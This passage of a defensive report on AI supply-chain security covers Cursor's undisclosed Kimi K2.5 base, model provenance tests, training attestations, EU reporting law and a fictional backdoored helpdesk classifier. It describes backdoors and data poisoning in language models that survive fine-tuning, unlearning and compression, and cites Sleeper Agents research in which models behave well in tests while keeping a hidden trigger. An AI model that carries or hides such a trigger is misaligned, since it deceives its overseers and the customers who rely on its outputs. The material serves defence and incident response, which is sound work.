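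The study also mainly covers models that write text, which made up 84% of the sample. Among the 1,266 text classifiers, the type most like the helpdesk product, 57% of records named a dataset.

None of the fields in the study records the base model or a hash of the weights, so a high score would not mean a vendor could trace a flaw. The helpdesk vendor can use a generator for a first draft, but its engineers will have to add the lineage, hashes and test results.

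### How Cursor's base model became known

A vendor may know what its product is built on and still not tell customers. The US company Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. In the announcement, Anysphere presented the model as its own work and did not mention that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

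VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours of the release, a developer using the name Fynn routed Cursor's internet traffic through a program on his computer that displayed each request. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and soon blocked it again. If it had done so from the start, users would have found the base model much harder to identify, because Composer 2 ran on remote servers and they had no weights to examine.

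Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Lee Robinson, a vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing power used to build Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi in the announcement. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which Cursor published the same month, names Kimi K2.5 as the starting point and describes the further training on code.

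In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor's use of Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, was part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor therefore had permission to use the model, but it is less clear whether it gave the required attribution. Kimi's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, and VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the licence's terms at first.

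Cursor handled its next release differently by naming the base model in the announcement. It launched Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Cursor's announcement, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, says that the model builds on Kimi K2.5 and that the company is training a much larger model from scratch.

Customers using Cursor's Composer 2 could not have connected a warning about Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on, with the product. One line in an SBOM for AI would have been enough to make the connection. Such a warning could still have been relevant after Cursor's extensive further training, since experiments have shown that flaws can survive fine-tuning. Nobody has reported that Kimi K2.5 made Composer 2 unsafe.

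### The House investigation

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open models. They wrote first to Anysphere and Airbnb, and in July to the delivery company DoorDash. In the foreword to their report, published on 20 November, they warn that companies can adapt and rename a model, then pass it into other products without disclosing its origin (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

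*Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes quite different uses at the three companies. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, including one for an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day. DoorDash reported 25 Chinese model families that had each cost at least $5,000 to run. It said that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately.

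Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They also noted that spending is a poor measure of how widely companies use models that are free to download. A vendor that looks for AI components in its purchasing records will likewise miss the free ones.

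The report combines two separate issues. The first is undisclosed lineage, and Cursor is the only clear example among the three companies. Airbnb's chief executive had spoken publicly about using Qwen in 2025, and the committees' letter to DoorDash cited a public post by one of its founders. The second is whether American companies should use Chinese models at all, even if they disclose it. The committees are concerned about flaws that ordinary tests may miss, dependence on suppliers who answer to Beijing, and Chinese developers copying the abilities of American models.

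On the second issue, Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, but it gave no timetable. Airbnb declined to comment on the report, and DoorDash and Cursor did not respond to requests for comment. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and say that it will raise costs for American companies and consumers. In Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, says that companies will ignore security to save money and blames the United States for failing to compete seriously in low-cost open models.

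The committees' 12 recommendations address both issues. They include an AI bill of materials and a standard for recording where models come from, which would both help regardless of a model's nationality, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The Trump administration has discussed requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, but *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Such a rule would have covered Composer 2, but it would not help customers of a product with a flawed American base model. There are also many Qwen models, so a notice that says only "uses Qwen" would not tell customers whether the product uses a flawed one.

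### Testing lineage that nobody has declared

A tester can sometimes identify a model's base by comparing it with likely candidates. The method depends on whether the tester has the weights.

A tester who doesn't have the weights can compare the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Ivica Nikolić, Teodora Baluta and Prateek Saxena gave the same prompts to a suspected derivative and a possible base model and counted how often both chose the same next word. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers compared the result with how often the suspected derivative agreed with several models known to be unrelated to it.

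For example, suppose the suspect model agrees with the possible base on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar unrelated model on 500. The difference of 0.10 is about 4.5 times its standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4/1000 + 0.5 × 0.5/1000) = 0.022, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Across more than 600 models, 5–10% of the relationships that the test reported were wrong, and it missed 10–20% of those that existed. The largest models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K2.5's trillion. Training as extensive as Cursor's might also make a derivative harder to recognise. Conversely, a model trained on another model's answers may resemble that model without containing any of its weights.

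A tester who has the weights can get stronger evidence that two models are related. Sally Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used the fact that the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. If two models started training from separate random numbers, unit 17 in one should be no more similar to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit in that layer. The tester measures how similar the models are, then repeatedly shuffles one model's units and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the chance that the original order gives a closer match than all of, say, 999 shuffled ones is 1 in 1,000.

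The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models (210 pairs in all). A dishonest developer could defeat it by shuffling the units before release. Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that withstands shuffling, but it doesn't give an exact probability of error.

False matches become more likely as the tester tries more candidates. Comparing one unknown model with the 161 base models that Ma and colleagues identified, at a 1% error rate, would produce one or two false matches on average. A tester who finds a match should therefore ask the vendor about it rather than make a public accusation. Finding no match is even weaker evidence, because the real base model may not be among the candidates.

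None of these tests identifies the training data. Michael Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several methods for detecting whether a particular text was in a language model's training data, and in most cases the methods did barely better than guessing. Customers still depend on the vendor's records to know which datasets were used.

### What signed training attestations add

Vendors normally write their own SBOMs for AI, and even a signed one may contain mistakes or lies. A training attestation is stronger evidence because the system that ran the training produces it automatically.

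For the helpdesk classifier, the training system would hash the base model, the dataset and the training program before starting. When training ended, it would hash the new weights and sign an attestation linking all four hashes. If an engineer had trained on the wrong version of the dataset, the dataset's hash in the attestation would not match the one in the record.

Erfan and colleagues list several research systems of this kind. AIBoMGen produces a signed record during training. Atlas also uses protected areas of a processor, which other programs cannot alter, and a public log that makes later changes visible. Laminator and AICert use special hardware to sign their evidence, so a customer does not have to rely entirely on the honesty of the company that trained the model.

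These systems show which files went into a training run, but not whether the files were any good. The evidence begins at the first attested step. If the vendor downloaded a base model without an attestation, the vendor's attestation proves that it used that exact file, but not how someone else made it. The attestation also needs to include the random numbers used in training, because the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe can depend on those alone.

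Few customers can ask for such evidence yet, because most published models don't have it. A vendor can still start with its own fine-tuning, where it controls the training system.

### What EU law requires suppliers to pass on

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosures compulsory, but it has large exceptions for exactly the components that vendors download from hubs.

Article 53 requires makers of general-purpose models to give companies that build products with a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. This includes its intended tasks, design, size, licence and input formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Makers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.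 Makers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

If a model's weights and design are public and it has a free and open-source licence, its maker doesn't have to supply the documentation for product builders, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to classify it as a systemic risk. The copyright policy and the public summary are still compulsory.

Small models usually fall outside Article 53. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, by a common estimate, so a base model with 300 million parameters trained on a trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²¹ calculations, less than 2% of the threshold.

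A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become responsible for it too. Under the guidelines, this normally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Robinson estimates that Cursor used about three times as much computing power as the original took. Cursor would therefore probably have to document its own changes for the EU market, unless Composer 2's focus on programming means it isn't a general-purpose model.

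Article 25 covers suppliers of components for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The supplier and the maker of the system must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will provide. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

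A classifier for ordinary support tickets isn't high-risk, but one that ranks emergency calls is. A customer who used the helpdesk product to rank emergency calls would become legally responsible as the system's maker, and the vendor would have to give that customer the necessary documents. The vendor can avoid this duty by stating clearly in advance that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system.

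### Whether lists reveal secrets or go unread

One of vendors' two main objections to giving customers these records is that the records reveal trade secrets and help attackers. A competitor could learn which base model works well, and an attacker who knows the base can prepare inputs that are more likely to fool the product.

Keeping the base model's name secret offers little protection when customers have the weights, as the helpdesk vendor's customers do. One of Cursor's customers identified its base model within hours, even without the weights. The name is also much more useful to an honest customer than to an attacker, who can try the attack with several popular base models until one works.

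The objection is stronger for training data. A dataset's name may reveal a confidential business partner, and a detailed description may expose information about people in the data. The vendor can keep a complete record and give customers a shorter one that lists the names, versions and hashes of public components and describes private data in general terms. The AI Act also protects trade secrets in both articles. A hash is usually safe to share, since nobody can reconstruct a large dataset from it.

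The second objection is that nobody will read the records, and the poor results with SBOMs after Log4Shell partly support it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says a record for AI is not enough unless organisations connect it to tools that search for vulnerabilities. Such tools need a reliable public list of flawed models, identified by name and hash. No list as comprehensive as the databases for ordinary software exists yet.

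For now, the helpdesk vendor will probably consult its record more often than anyone else. The record is still worth keeping, because it takes only a few hours per release and saves the vendor from having to reconstruct the lineage in an emergency. Customers may find a short plain-language notice more useful than the full record. The notice could include the name of the base model, whether any data leaves the customer's servers, and where to find the full record. The vendor should send an updated notice whenever it changes the base model, because a customer that approved the old model has not approved its replacement.

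## Repairing a product when a shared component proves faulty

Suppose a year after the helpdesk product's release, researchers find a backdoor in harbour-small 1.1, the fictional base model of its ticket classifier. Classifiers built on the model treat messages containing a certain phrase as unimportant. The vendor has to learn of the finding, identify which releases contain the model, decide whether they are exposed, limit the harm, replace the classifier, test the replacement, tell customers and withdraw the old copies. Companies follow the same order when a software library proves faulty, but several steps are harder with a model.

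### Learning of the flaw

Existing practice works fairly well for the ordinary code around a model. According to Mascellino, on 19 March 2026 the security company Zafran reported two of the Diffusers flaws described earlier, and Hugging Face released a repaired version 43 days later. Public notices followed in May. Zafran published its full research on 27 July, so users had almost three months to update before attackers could read the details.

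A vendor has no comparable way to hear about a fault in weights. Hugging Face lets anyone download a public model without an account, so when it removes one, it cannot notify everyone who has a copy. A deletion may also have nothing to do with security. In August 2024, Runway deleted its models from Hugging Face, including a widely used copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and gave no public reason. Programs that downloaded the model by name stopped working, while products that shipped with the weights kept working.

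The helpdesk vendor keeps its own copy of harbour-small, so it needs a script that checks the original page daily and alerts an engineer if the page changes or disappears. The engineer would then have to ask the publisher or the hub why.

### Why a flawed model may have no CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system numbers publicly known software flaws. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* list the kinds of organisation that assign these numbers, including software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams. Most tools that warn companies about faulty components search for CVE numbers.

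Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that model weights should rarely get a CVE. It proposes two tests: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. Most attacks fail both tests, because nearly any model can be fooled or made to leak training data if an attacker can query it freely. Nvidia compares this with an application that passes unchecked commands to a database, where the flaw is in the application because the database is working as designed. Likewise, if a pickle file runs malicious code, the fault is in the file format or the library that opens it.

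The argument is persuasive for general weaknesses. Nvidia accepts one possible exception, a deliberately backdoored model, but says that checking a model's origin and authenticity is often a better answer even then. Those checks help a vendor still choosing a model, but they don't alert one that has already shipped it. Nvidia also publishes models, so it has an interest in how many of them receive CVE numbers.

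Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* points out that a traditional notice requires a clear cause, steps that reproduce the fault, a list of affected versions and a supplier responsible for the repair. The harbour-small backdoor has a clear cause and is easy to reproduce, but nobody could complete the list of affected versions, because it would have to include every derivative that kept the backdoor.

Even ordinary flaws are hard to match with products. At the CVE Program's July 2026 online forum on flaws found with AI tools, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat blamed this on inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers. Daniel Larson of CISA described flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign a CVE number. Both problems are common among models on a hub.

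### Who accepts reports

Someone who finds a flaw in a model can choose among several places to report it, and none of them covers every case:

- **The model's maker** is the only one who can correct the original. An anonymous publisher may never reply, and a public comment on the model's page would tell attackers too.
- **The hub** can remove malicious files or put a warning on them. Hugging Face accepts such reports, but is less likely to settle an argument about how a model behaves.
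- **A CVE numbering authority** can publish a notice that security tools will recognise, if it accepts that the flaw qualifies.
- **The CERT Coordination Center** at Carnegie Mellon University helps researchers and suppliers agree on a repair before publication. This is most useful when a flaw affects several companies.
- **The AI Vulnerability Database**, a volunteer project, publishes entries on faults in models' behaviour, including bias. Few companies' tools search it.

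A researcher who wants vendors to act should give the model's name, its version and the hashes of the affected files. Anyone with an old copy can then identify it, even after the model's download page has gone.

### Finding the affected releases

If the record is complete, the vendor can search for the hash of the base model, harbour-small 1.1, and find every release of the classifier derived from it. The search has to follow the links between components because the classifier's hash differs from the base model's.

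An ordinary SBOM may not show that a product contains a faulty model. CISA's guidance allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code, and an author could read that as covering model weights. A customer who searches such an SBOM for harbour-small and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the product is safe. Olandt recommended putting upstream references into SBOMs as package URLs, which give a component's source, name and version on one line in a standard format. The format for Hugging Face models can include the exact commit, so a program could match the line to a warning.

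The vendor also has to know which customers have which release. It should check its trial version, its container images and any copies customers have fine-tuned or compressed, since all may contain the same fault.

### What a VEX statement would say

The vendor next issues a VEX statement to tell customers whether the flaw affects the product. The statement names the product version and the flaw, and gives one of four statuses: under investigation, not affected, affected or fixed. The flaw doesn't need a CVE number, but customers' tools can match the statement with a warning only if both use the same identifier.

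VEX suits malicious code in a model file better than it suits a backdoor in the weights. If harbour-small's pickle file contained malicious code, a vendor that had converted the weights to Safetensors could state "not affected" and give the standard reason that the vulnerable code is not present. No standard reason fits a backdoor as well, because the planted behaviour has no separate piece of code and fine-tuning may have weakened it without removing it.

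The vendor therefore needs test results. Its engineers could add the phrase to 3,000 urgent tickets and count how many the classifier marks as routine. If it marks none as routine, they can say with 95% confidence that the phrase works less than 0.1% of the time. The vendor could then fairly describe the product as "not affected" by that phrase, though other wording might still work. If the researchers had withheld the phrase, the engineers could not run this test, and the vendor should say "under investigation" or "affected".

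Suppose 310 of 1,000 tickets change in the 16-bit version and 420 in the 4-bit version. In the statement, the vendor would list both versions as affected, describe a temporary measure and say when it expects to have a replacement. The vendor should publish the statement the same day and update it as the work proceeds.

### Containing the fault

The simplest measure is to switch off the urgency label and let staff read every ticket. The 400 customers receive 400,000 tickets a month between them, or about 45 per working day for an average customer. At 20 seconds a ticket, reading them all would take about 15 minutes a day. A much larger customer would need another solution.

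The vendor could also filter inputs by sending every ticket that contains the phrase to a person. This filter would take a few hours to write and test. It should not delete those tickets, because some may be genuine. But part of a trigger can be enough to set off a backdoor, as described earlier, so a filter for the exact phrase could let many attacks through.

### Comparing the repairs

The times in the table are estimates for a small classifier like the helpdesk vendor's. Repairing a large model takes much longer.

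| Repair | Time | Cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs | Hours | Low | Easy to test on the known phrase, weak on variations |
| Return to an earlier classifier | Hours | Low | Strong if the earlier one has a different base, otherwise none |
| Retrain on corrected data from the same base | Days | Moderate | Strong for a fault in the fine-tuning data, weak for one in the base |
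| Fine-tune a different base | One to two weeks | Highest, because everything needs testing | Strong for this fault, but the new base may have others |
| Unlearning | Days | Moderate | Weak for poisoned data |

Rolling back is the quickest real repair, but it works only if the vendor has kept the old weights. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig, quoted by Mascellino, advises backing up weights as rigorously as databases. The engineers must also check which model the old classifier was built from. If versions 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 all derive from harbour-small 1.1, going back from 4.2 to 4.0 leaves the fault in place. An older classifier may also do worse on current tickets or depend on a library with known flaws.

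Retraining is suitable when the fault is in the vendor's own dataset, because the engineers can start again from weights that weren't trained on the bad records. It isn't suitable for a backdoor in the base model, because Zhan and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that ordinary fine-tuning can leave such a backdoor working at least a fifth of the time.

If the vendor knows the trigger phrase, it can train the classifier on correctly labelled tickets that contain it. This should weaken the backdoor, but it is risky if the vendor has only guessed the phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained backdoored models to behave well on inputs that had provoked the bad behaviour without the true trigger. The models learned to recognise the true trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor.

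Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without training it again from the beginning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several methods on image classifiers and language models, and the methods failed to remove the effects of poisoned data even with generous computing power. Compression can also undo unlearning. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that, after unlearning, language models retained on average 21% of the text they were meant to forget when run at full 16-bit precision, and 83% after 4-bit compression. A vendor that tested only the 16-bit version would not detect this increase.

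For the harbour-small backdoor, the vendor should release the filter immediately and then fine-tune a different base model. With the filter in place, the engineers have less reason to rush testing the replacement.

### Testing what the repair breaks

A replacement model can be more accurate overall but worse at something a customer relies on. Suppose the old classifier labels 9,400 of 10,000 test tickets correctly and the new one labels 9,500 correctly. The new one might have corrected 350 of the old mistakes and introduced 250 others. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) calls the new mistakes "negative flips" and proposes training methods that reduce them.

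The engineers should read all 250. If 40 of them are reports of failed backups, a customer who used to see those reports within minutes may now not see them until the next day. The engineers also need to repeat the trigger test on both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions, using variations of the phrase. Running the old and new classifiers side by side for a few days at two or three customers would reveal problems that don't appear in the test tickets.

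### Notifying customers and withdrawing old copies

The first notice should tell customers which versions are affected, what an attacker could do and how to apply the temporary measure. It should also ask them to search past tickets for the phrase, because the backdoor may already have hidden something. If the phrase were still secret, publishing it would help attackers, so the vendor would do better to release the filter first.

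Deleting the download link does not fully withdraw the old classifier, because copies remain in container images, the vendor's internal store and customers' backups. A customer who restores a server from last month's backup also restores the backdoor. To prevent this, the vendor can send customers a list of withdrawn models' hashes and have the product block any model whose hash is listed, though a server restored from backup needs the current list before it starts work. The vendor should keep one isolated copy of the classifier for its investigation.

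### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires many of these steps. It covers software and connected devices and puts most duties on the "manufacturer", the company that sells a product under its own name. The helpdesk vendor is therefore the manufacturer of the product it sells to EU customers, even though someone else made the base model.

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. Under that guidance, which is not legally binding, the Act usually applies to software that customers install and not to software that runs remotely. The vendor would therefore probably avoid these duties if it sold the product only as a hosted service.

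The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, sets three starting dates. The rules on the bodies that assess products have applied since 11 June 2026, and Article 14, on reporting, since 11 September 2026. The rest of the Act follows on 11 December 2027. Article 14 also covers products already on sale. It requires a manufacturer to report any "actively exploited vulnerability", meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration would not count. The manufacturer must send:

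1. an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploited flaw
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, describing the product, the flaw, the attack and any measures taken
3. a final report within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available.

Severe incidents, such as an intruder putting malicious code into the product, have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification. In both cases the manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and if it is slow, the authorities may inform them.

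Companies send reports to a national incident response team through the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance ties "becoming aware" to existing rules on data breaches. Under those rules, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred.

### Due diligence and free components

When the Act's main duties start in December 2027, manufacturers will have to take due care that third-party components, including free ones, don't compromise their products. The Act doesn't specify which checks are enough for a model. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, fix it in its own product and share any code it wrote for the fix. It must also keep an SBOM, but this has to cover only "top-level dependencies", so a vendor might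 comply without listing the base model behind its classifier.

Manufacturers must normally handle flaws for at least five years and provide security updates free of charge. The publisher of a free model has made no such promise, so the vendor could have to support a base model long after the publisher stops maintaining it. Where technically feasible, the vendor must also release security updates separately from new functions. This is easy with the filter but may be impossible with a new classifier, because the same file that repairs the fault also changes other labels.

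A company that breaches its main duties or its reporting duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The fines apply only from December 2027 because the article on fines is not among the provisions that took effect early.

Someone who publishes free and open-source software without any commercial activity has none of a manufacturer's duties. Orrick notes that this changes if the publisher charges for the software, or requires users' personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for commercial use count as "stewards". They need a security policy and must report some exploited flaws and incidents, but cannot be fined. The article that extends reporting to stewards applies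 from December 2027, and ENISA's platform page says "once applicable". ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) is less clear, because it lists stewards beside manufacturers, which could suggest that they must report already.

It is unclear how these exemptions apply to models. The Act defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code, but many publishers release weights without the training code or data. A lawyer could argue that such a model doesn't qualify.

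Related rules have changed since the Cyber Resilience Act passed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881 supplementing Cyber Resilience Act* describes a regulation on when national teams may delay forwarding a report. An amendment to the AI Act aligned its cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*. A separate proposal, still under negotiation in May 2026, would create one entry point for incident reports under several EU laws. The title of the draft that the Council of the EU (2026) was discussing at that time doesn't list the Cyber Resilience Act among the laws to be amended.

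### Product liability in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product harms someone. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still cover older ones. EU countries must write the directive into national law by the same date, so a vendor needs to check the version in each country where it sells.

The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Claims can cover death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Businesses can't use the directive to recover their own losses, so most of the 400 customers would have to rely on their contracts with the vendor. A patient might have a claim if a hospital's report of a failed system went to the wrong queue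 and treatment came too late.

If a component makes the product defective, the injured person can claim from the vendor, the component's maker or both. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so if harbour-small came from a volunteer, the vendor would face the claim alone. An attacker's part in the harm would not reduce what the vendor owes the injured person.

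Two of the vendor's defences matter here. It can argue that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product, but not if the cause was software or a missing security update within its control. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what the most advanced knowledge would have revealed, so a vendor can't use cost as an excuse for skipping an available scan, though it may still argue that no scanner can rule out every backdoor. This second defence becomes much weaker once researchers have published the flaw and the vendor could have sent out an update, and some countries may exclude it.

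A vendor's records can determine the outcome of a product liability case, because a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence and presume the product was defective if the vendor doesn't comply.

### Supplier attestations in the United States

The US government no longer requires all its software suppliers to attest to secure development. A 2022 policy required agencies to collect a signed statement from the producer of each software product they used, and in March 2024 the government issued a common form for it, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The form covered how a company develops software and included nothing specific to models or training data.

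On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office cancelled the policy. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called it "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide what assurance it needs. Agencies may still use the form and write contracts that require an SBOM on request. For a cloud service, that SBOM should describe the software actually running. The administration had already dropped a plan to put the form into federal purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). A vendor that sells to several agencies may now receive a different request from each.

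### The same flaw with and without a record

The following timeline compares two versions of the helpdesk vendor. One has a complete component record and searches it every morning for models named in new warnings. The other has neither the record nor the search, and the engineer who chose the base model has left. All dates and durations are invented, so the comparison illustrates where the time goes and does not measure it. It also assumes that:

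- researchers publish the harbour-small backdoor, with its phrase and the file hashes, at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027
- releases 4.0 to 4.2 contain the backdoor and run at 380 customers, while the other 20 have an older release with a different base
- on 20 February an attacker used the phrase to hide a report of a break-in at a German customer
- a filter takes one working day, and a replacement on a new base takes nine.

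| Event | With a record | Without a record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor learns of a problem | Monday 1 March, from its search | Thursday 18 March, from the German customer |
| Vendor confirms that the phrase works | 1 March | Friday 19 March |
| First notice | 1 March, to 380 customers | 19 March, to all 400 |
| Vendor is reasonably certain of a real attack | Wednesday 3 March, noon | 19 March, noon |
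| Filter released, old installers withdrawn | Tuesday 2 March | Monday 22 March |
| 24-hour warning due | Thursday 4 March, noon | Saturday 20 March, noon |
| 72-hour notification due | Saturday 6 March, noon | Monday 22 March, noon |
| Final report due | Tuesday 16 March | Monday 5 April |
| Vendor identifies the base model as the cause | 1 March | Friday 2 April |
| Replacement released | Friday 12 March | Thursday 15 April |

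In the first case, the German customer finds the hidden report because the vendor used its notice to ask everyone to search for the phrase. In the second, the customer's own investigators find it weeks later and ask why the product marked it as routine.

Without the record, the replacement arrives 34 days later. Half of that delay comes from learning of the problem on 18 March instead of 1 March, and most of the rest comes from a wrong repair. The engineers suspect the dataset from an anonymous account, so they clean it and fine-tune the same base again, but the phrase still works. They then compare the classifier's weights with those of public models and find the match. The 380 customers are unprotected for 21 days before the filter is available, compared with one day when the record exists.

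A missing record doesn't extend the legal deadlines. The vendor must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain that somebody has exploited its product, even if it doesn't yet know which component is at fault. In the second case, that warning is due on a Saturday, two weeks before the engineers find the cause. The filter counts as a mitigating measure and starts the 14-day period for the final report, so the report is due ten days before the replacement is ready.

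The record was only part of the reason the vendor could quickly connect the warning with its product. The researchers published the phrase, so an engineer who happened to read the warning could have typed it into a test ticket and seen the fault within minutes. If the researchers had withheld the phrase, the record would have been the vendor's only quick way to make the connection.

In both versions, the vendor still depends on customers to install the update. If 140 of the 380 customers install updates by hand, some of them will still be running the old classifier in May, and the vendor may have to telephone them.

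## How a customer can judge and contain a vendor's AI component

One of the helpdesk vendor's 400 customers is a hospital that runs the product on its own server. The hospital therefore has a copy of the classifier's weights, but nobody on its staff could analyse them. It has to judge the classifier largely from what the vendor provides, then set up the product to limit the damage if that judgement is wrong.

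### Questions to ask the vendor

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Answers that should worry the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Which base model and version does the product use? | A component record with names, versions and the hash of each shipped file | "Our own AI", or only the name of a model family |
| What data did you train it on? | Named datasets with their sources, and any unknowns marked | "Publicly available data", or a claim to know everything about a stranger's base model |
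| Which checks did you run on the file we will receive? | A dated report with the file's hash, the tests and the failures | A report on a different version, or a promise that the model has no backdoor |
| What can the feature read, change and contact? | A list of permissions and network addresses | "It needs administrator access" |
| Who will tell us about a flaw, and how soon? | A named contact, a deadline in the contract and an example of a past notice | "We post updates on our website" |
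| Can we switch the feature off or go back a version? | A demonstration | "That would need a new release" |

If the vendor writes that it scans every model, the hospital has only the vendor's word for it. A test report is better evidence, but it may describe a different file. The hospital received the 4-bit classifier because its server is small, and the vendor's record lists that file with a hash beginning e217. An administrator can compute the installed file's hash in a minute or so and compare it with the one in the test report. If the report gives the 16-bit version's hash, which begins with 3fa8, the tests don't cover what the hospital runs. A matching hash shows that the report is about the right file, but not that the vendor did the tests well. To find that out, the hospital would have to repeat some of them or pay someone else to.

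A customer of a hosted service has no model file to hash, but it can ask the provider for the exact model version and run the same hundred test tickets every week. A sudden change in the answers suggests that the provider has changed something, although some models' answers vary even when nothing has changed.

Security certificates are useful evidence about the company but weak evidence about the model. In a SOC 2 Type II report, for example, an auditor assesses whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The report might show that few people can alter the vendor's installer, but it usually won't show where the base model came from.

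If a vendor says that fine-tuning or compression has made a downloaded model safe, the hospital should ask for test results from the finished model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists both among the techniques that can disrupt hidden malware and reduce some poisoning. But in the experiments described earlier, fine-tuning often failed to remove backdoors, and compression activated some.

### Three guides for buyers

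The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, is short and broad. It gives one key question for each of ten risks, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" It tells buyers to require an SBOM and an SBOM for AI, or equivalent documents. Each organisation has to decide which measures to prioritise and what counts as a good answer.

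The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is over 100 pages long and leaves buyers much less to work out themselves. The council is a coalition of US health organisations and companies. One of the guide's two leaders runs Censinet, which sells risk-assessment software to hospitals. The guide covers every stage from deciding whether AI is needed to shutting a system down. It includes sample contract language, 25 general questions for vendors and 69 about AI. Buyers rate each product's impact as low, medium, high or critical, and ask more questions about riskier products. Small and rural organisations are meant to start with a baseline set of questions, but the list doesn't show which ones those are.

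The 94 questions include no request for a model file's hash or for tests of the compressed version, so the hospital should add both. The classifier's team label is probably low or medium impact on the council's scale, because staff can spot and correct a misrouted ticket. The urgency label could be high impact if a delayed report of a failed clinical system affected several patients.

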